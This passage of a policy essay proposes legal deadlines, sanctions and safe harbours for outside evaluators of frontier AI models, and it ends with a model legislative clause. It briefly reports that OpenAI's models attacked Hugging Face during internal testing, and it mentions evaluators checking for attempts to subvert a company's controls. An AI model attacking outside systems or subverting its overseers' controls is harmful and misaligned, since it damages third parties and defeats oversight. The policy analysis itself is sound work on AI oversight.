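OpenAI's November agreements are narrower, giving assessors some of the resources that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR, for example, can sample saved versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and read the monitoring records. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but thinks it falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

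Employee-level access doesn't suit every applicant. A university team studying a released model could work through a controlled interface that shows the model's reasoning and offers a version with fewer safeguards. The developer could reserve access to internal systems for evaluators working on its premises.

### Separate limits for each party

The regulator might have 60 working days to decide on accreditation. No model release is pending at that stage, so there is time to decide carefully. Once a developer gives notice of a new model, the regulator should name the evaluators within about three days.

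Ten days is enough only if the developer has a standard contract, accounts and a contact person ready before the notice. A new developer could struggle to meet the deadline for its first model, though later ones should be easier.

Evaluators also need a guaranteed minimum period of access, or a developer could open access promptly and close it a week later. Twenty working days is a reasonable minimum for testing a model through queries. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects a broader look at the company to take at least several months. Even a narrow investigation can overrun. METR and Redwood Research planned two days on site at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation but needed six, because they had to clear up questions about the data. They also couldn't query the model involved. Days on which the promised access doesn't work should therefore not count towards the minimum.

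The developer's review of the findings also needs a time limit. If the limit is ten working days, the findings could appear 52 days after the notice, by which time the frontier would have moved about two points.

Charnock and colleagues would prefer evaluators to stay in the company permanently and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A permanent team would still need a deadline for the company to answer its requests, and a team from one organisation would not help researchers elsewhere.

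### Pauses for security, and silence

Most security checks are checks on people, which the regulator can complete during accreditation. International nuclear inspections work similarly, with countries approving individual inspectors beforehand and limiting them to agreed points in a facility. The AI regulator should decide who passes these checks, because developers could otherwise cite security to reject every evaluator who criticizes them.

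A developer may discover a real problem after the notice, such as a flaw in the interface that could expose the weights. The law could let the developer pause access to that item for up to five working days while access to the rest goes ahead. As under the DSA, the developer would have to offer an alternative. If the pause also extends the developer's wait to use its model, the developer has little reason to invent a problem.

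The law needs a different rule for each party that misses a deadline. If the regulator doesn't decide on accreditation in time, the applicant could get provisional approval to test released models through the public interface, with protection against having accounts closed. Anyone can already use those models, so the added danger is small. Automatic approval for every kind of access would be reckless, since the applicant might work for a hostile government.

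A developer's model should be delayed only if the developer itself fails to respond. If the regulator fails to name evaluators for a new model, the developer could choose them from the accredited list. If the evaluators don't show up, their 20-day period should still run.

### A fine or a hold on the model

A fine punishes a developer for being late. A hold prevents it from releasing the model, or using it internally, until evaluators have access.

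The hypothetical firm in the earlier delay example gained €200,000 for each day it kept outsiders away. By refusing access for 30 days, it gains €6 million and may escape a fine. Suppose its new model would bring in €10 million a day. A hold on the model's release for the same 30 days costs the firm €300 million in sales and doesn't require an investigation. Speed also matters, because the frontier would have moved more than 27 points in the time the Commission took to fine X.

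The hold is also easier for the regulator to administer than most plans to block dangerous models, because checking whether evaluators have working access is much simpler than deciding whether a model is safe.

Holding back a model's release has serious drawbacks, though. If the hold lasted until evaluators were satisfied, a slow or hostile team could keep a product off the market, and the regulator would face pressure to cut the tests short. The hold should therefore end once evaluators have had access for a fixed testing period, whatever they conclude. The law would still need a separate power to block models that the tests show to be dangerous. It should also exempt urgent fixes, or a dangerous flaw could stay in a released model while its replacement waits.

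Another exemption, for contained tests, is harder to avoid because a developer has to run a new model to find out whether it is safe. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during this kind of internal testing, so a hold with that exemption would not have stopped them.

A released model can be held back only by withdrawing it from customers, so a daily penalty that starts on the first late day suits that case better. Neither sanction should replace liability for harm. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with Amodei's statement that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability.

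### How this fits Amodei's proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower gains in AI capabilities, with embedded evaluators as the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for US legislation. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

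The speed limit would stop a developer from using a much stronger model to improve the next generation until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen. A 60-day wait leaves room for the limits suggested above: 10 days to open access, 28 calendar days of testing and 14 to review the findings. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, but a new team admitted on day 10 would have only four days left, so only evaluators already working inside the company could make much use of it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's first assignment at OpenAI, which gives six people four months, longer than even a 90-day wait.

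Amodei's 60-day wait and an access deadline would work best if the law connected them, for example by starting the wait only when evaluators get access. If the 60 days run whether or not anyone is testing the model, a developer can admit evaluators on day 55 and still finish the wait on time.

Developers will object to the lost time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is that small because research continues with the best model already in use. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they aren't independent.

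Lifland thinks even this is too little. He supports embedded evaluators and giving the government power to block models, but he also wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. If he is right that making superintelligence safe will take many years, giving researchers access on time can reveal problems without providing the time needed to solve them.

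### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Researchers who test a released model without an invitation may break the developer's terms of use, for example by trying to make the model give dangerous answers. The developer could close their accounts or sue them. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues for two safe harbours, one against legal reprisals and one against account suspensions. There is a precedent in software security, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that organisations promise not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the published rules.

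Charnock and colleagues suggest that each contract with an evaluator include such a promise and preserve the right to blow the whistle, but a contract protects only the people who sign it. *Frontier AI Auditing* also asks policymakers for targeted safe harbours, available only to those who follow established good practice. It says policymakers should avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for harm.

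The statute should protect a researcher from lawsuits for making a model write working malware on an isolated computer, but not for then trying the malware on a hospital. Requiring researchers to notify the developer before publishing is reasonable, provided the developer can't use the requirement to postpone publication indefinitely.

A law could refer to a published standard for much of the detail and add the dates and penalties. For example, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which Charnock and colleagues discussed in their January paper, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the features under test.

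### Objections

#### Stolen weights, misuse and trade secrets

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker who broke into an evaluator's account might copy the weights, disable safety controls or plant a backdoor. They propose that evaluators work on site instead. An evaluator using a company laptop in a supervised room is less exposed than one who connects from a university network, and stolen passwords are among the most common ways into an organisation. However, small or distant teams may be unable to send anyone for a month.

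Named accounts and activity logs would limit misuse of a version of the model without safeguards. If researchers can't pass the security checks, the developer could run their tests for them, though it would then see the test questions.

Evaluators inside a company will inevitably learn things outside their task, for instance by overhearing colleagues. Charnock and colleagues point to US banking, where certain senior examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. They argue that a strict enough rule could make an evaluator less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

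Courts could also order developers to hand over evaluators' records. A US judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, a developer that admits evaluators takes a risk that competitors can avoid by refusing them. A law that applied to all developers would remove that disadvantage.

#### Too few evaluators

Suppose six developers each produce four new frontier models a year. If six people spend a month on each model, the 24 assessments need the equivalent of 12 full-time evaluators. If they spend four months, as Apollo Research's team will at OpenAI, the figure rises to 48. The work would also bunch up when several developers finish models at once.

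Those are small numbers for a large industry, but few people have the skills to evaluate these models, and Gyges already considers METR too thinly staffed to check Anthropic. The law could cover only the most capable models at first and add others as more evaluators qualify.

Money is less of an obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more, though these figures are very uncertain. Twenty-four basic audits a year would cost about $7 million to $14 million. Developers could pay a levy to the regulator, which would pay the evaluators, so that no evaluator depended for income on the company it was studying.

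#### Rushed tests and false comfort

A developer could advertise that outsiders had tested its model even if they had learned very little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) strongly supports embedded evaluations but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an audit lasting a few weeks can't detect deliberate concealment or training runs that the company hasn't disclosed.

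A minimum testing period helps, but the form of the report matters too. Apollo Research wants evaluators to try to disprove specific safety claims. Readers can then see which claims held up and which nobody could check. One of Apollo's questions at OpenAI is whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert the company's controls.

The terms of publication can still weaken such a report. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. A law should guarantee researchers that right and forbid developers from presenting an assessment as official approval.

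#### Leaving it to government institutes

Gyges contrasts METR with a bank regulator because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Other dangerous industries rely on state oversight. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant.

This is a strong argument for giving a public authority the power to compel access, but a weaker one against independent testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that governments alone are unlikely to have the expertise, capacity and agility the work requires. A government can also lose interest, as when the US consumer finance agency turned against its own rule on bank data. Amodei proposes mandatory tests but leaves open whether government agencies, organisations they license, or both would run them.

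The authority could enforce the deadline and handle secrets that no private group should hold, while independent evaluators choose their own questions and publish the answers.

### A model clause

1. A developer must notify the regulator before it releases a new frontier model or first uses it outside contained tests. A model is new if it is materially more capable than the last one that evaluators examined, or if a change in training could materially alter its behaviour.
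2. Within three days of the notice, the regulator names two evaluators from its list of accredited teams. If it fails to do so, the developer chooses them from the list.
3. Within ten days of the notice, the developer gives the evaluators the same access as its own staff who assess similar risks. It may withhold an item only for a specific security reason that the regulator accepts, and must offer the closest safe alternative.
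4. The evaluators choose their own questions and have at least 20 working days. Days on which the access doesn't work properly do not count.
5. Until it has given access, the developer may run the model only in contained tests. Until the 20 working days are over, it may not release the model or use it to develop another. Urgent safety fixes to a released model are exempt if the developer reports them the same day.
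6. Accredited researchers may apply to test any released model. The developer must give them access within ten days and pays a penalty for each day it is late.
7. Evaluators and researchers may publish their findings. The developer has ten working days to request the removal of security details, trade secrets or personal data, but not of unfavourable conclusions. It may not sue or exclude anyone for testing in good faith under these rules.

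The weakness is in the first paragraph, which lets the developer decide whether it has a new model to report. A frontier that rises 14 points a year rises little more than one point a month, so a company that updates its model every few weeks could describe each version as a minor change. Comparing each version with the last one that evaluators examined limits this problem for capabilities, but is less effective for alignment, because a change in training can alter a model's behaviour without affecting its scores.

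Outsiders also can't see a model that a developer uses only internally. Embedded evaluators might notice it, an employee might report it, or an inspector might find it on an unannounced visit, but they could all miss it because a developer can have many saved versions of its models. If the developer sends no notice and nobody finds out about the model, the ten days never begin.
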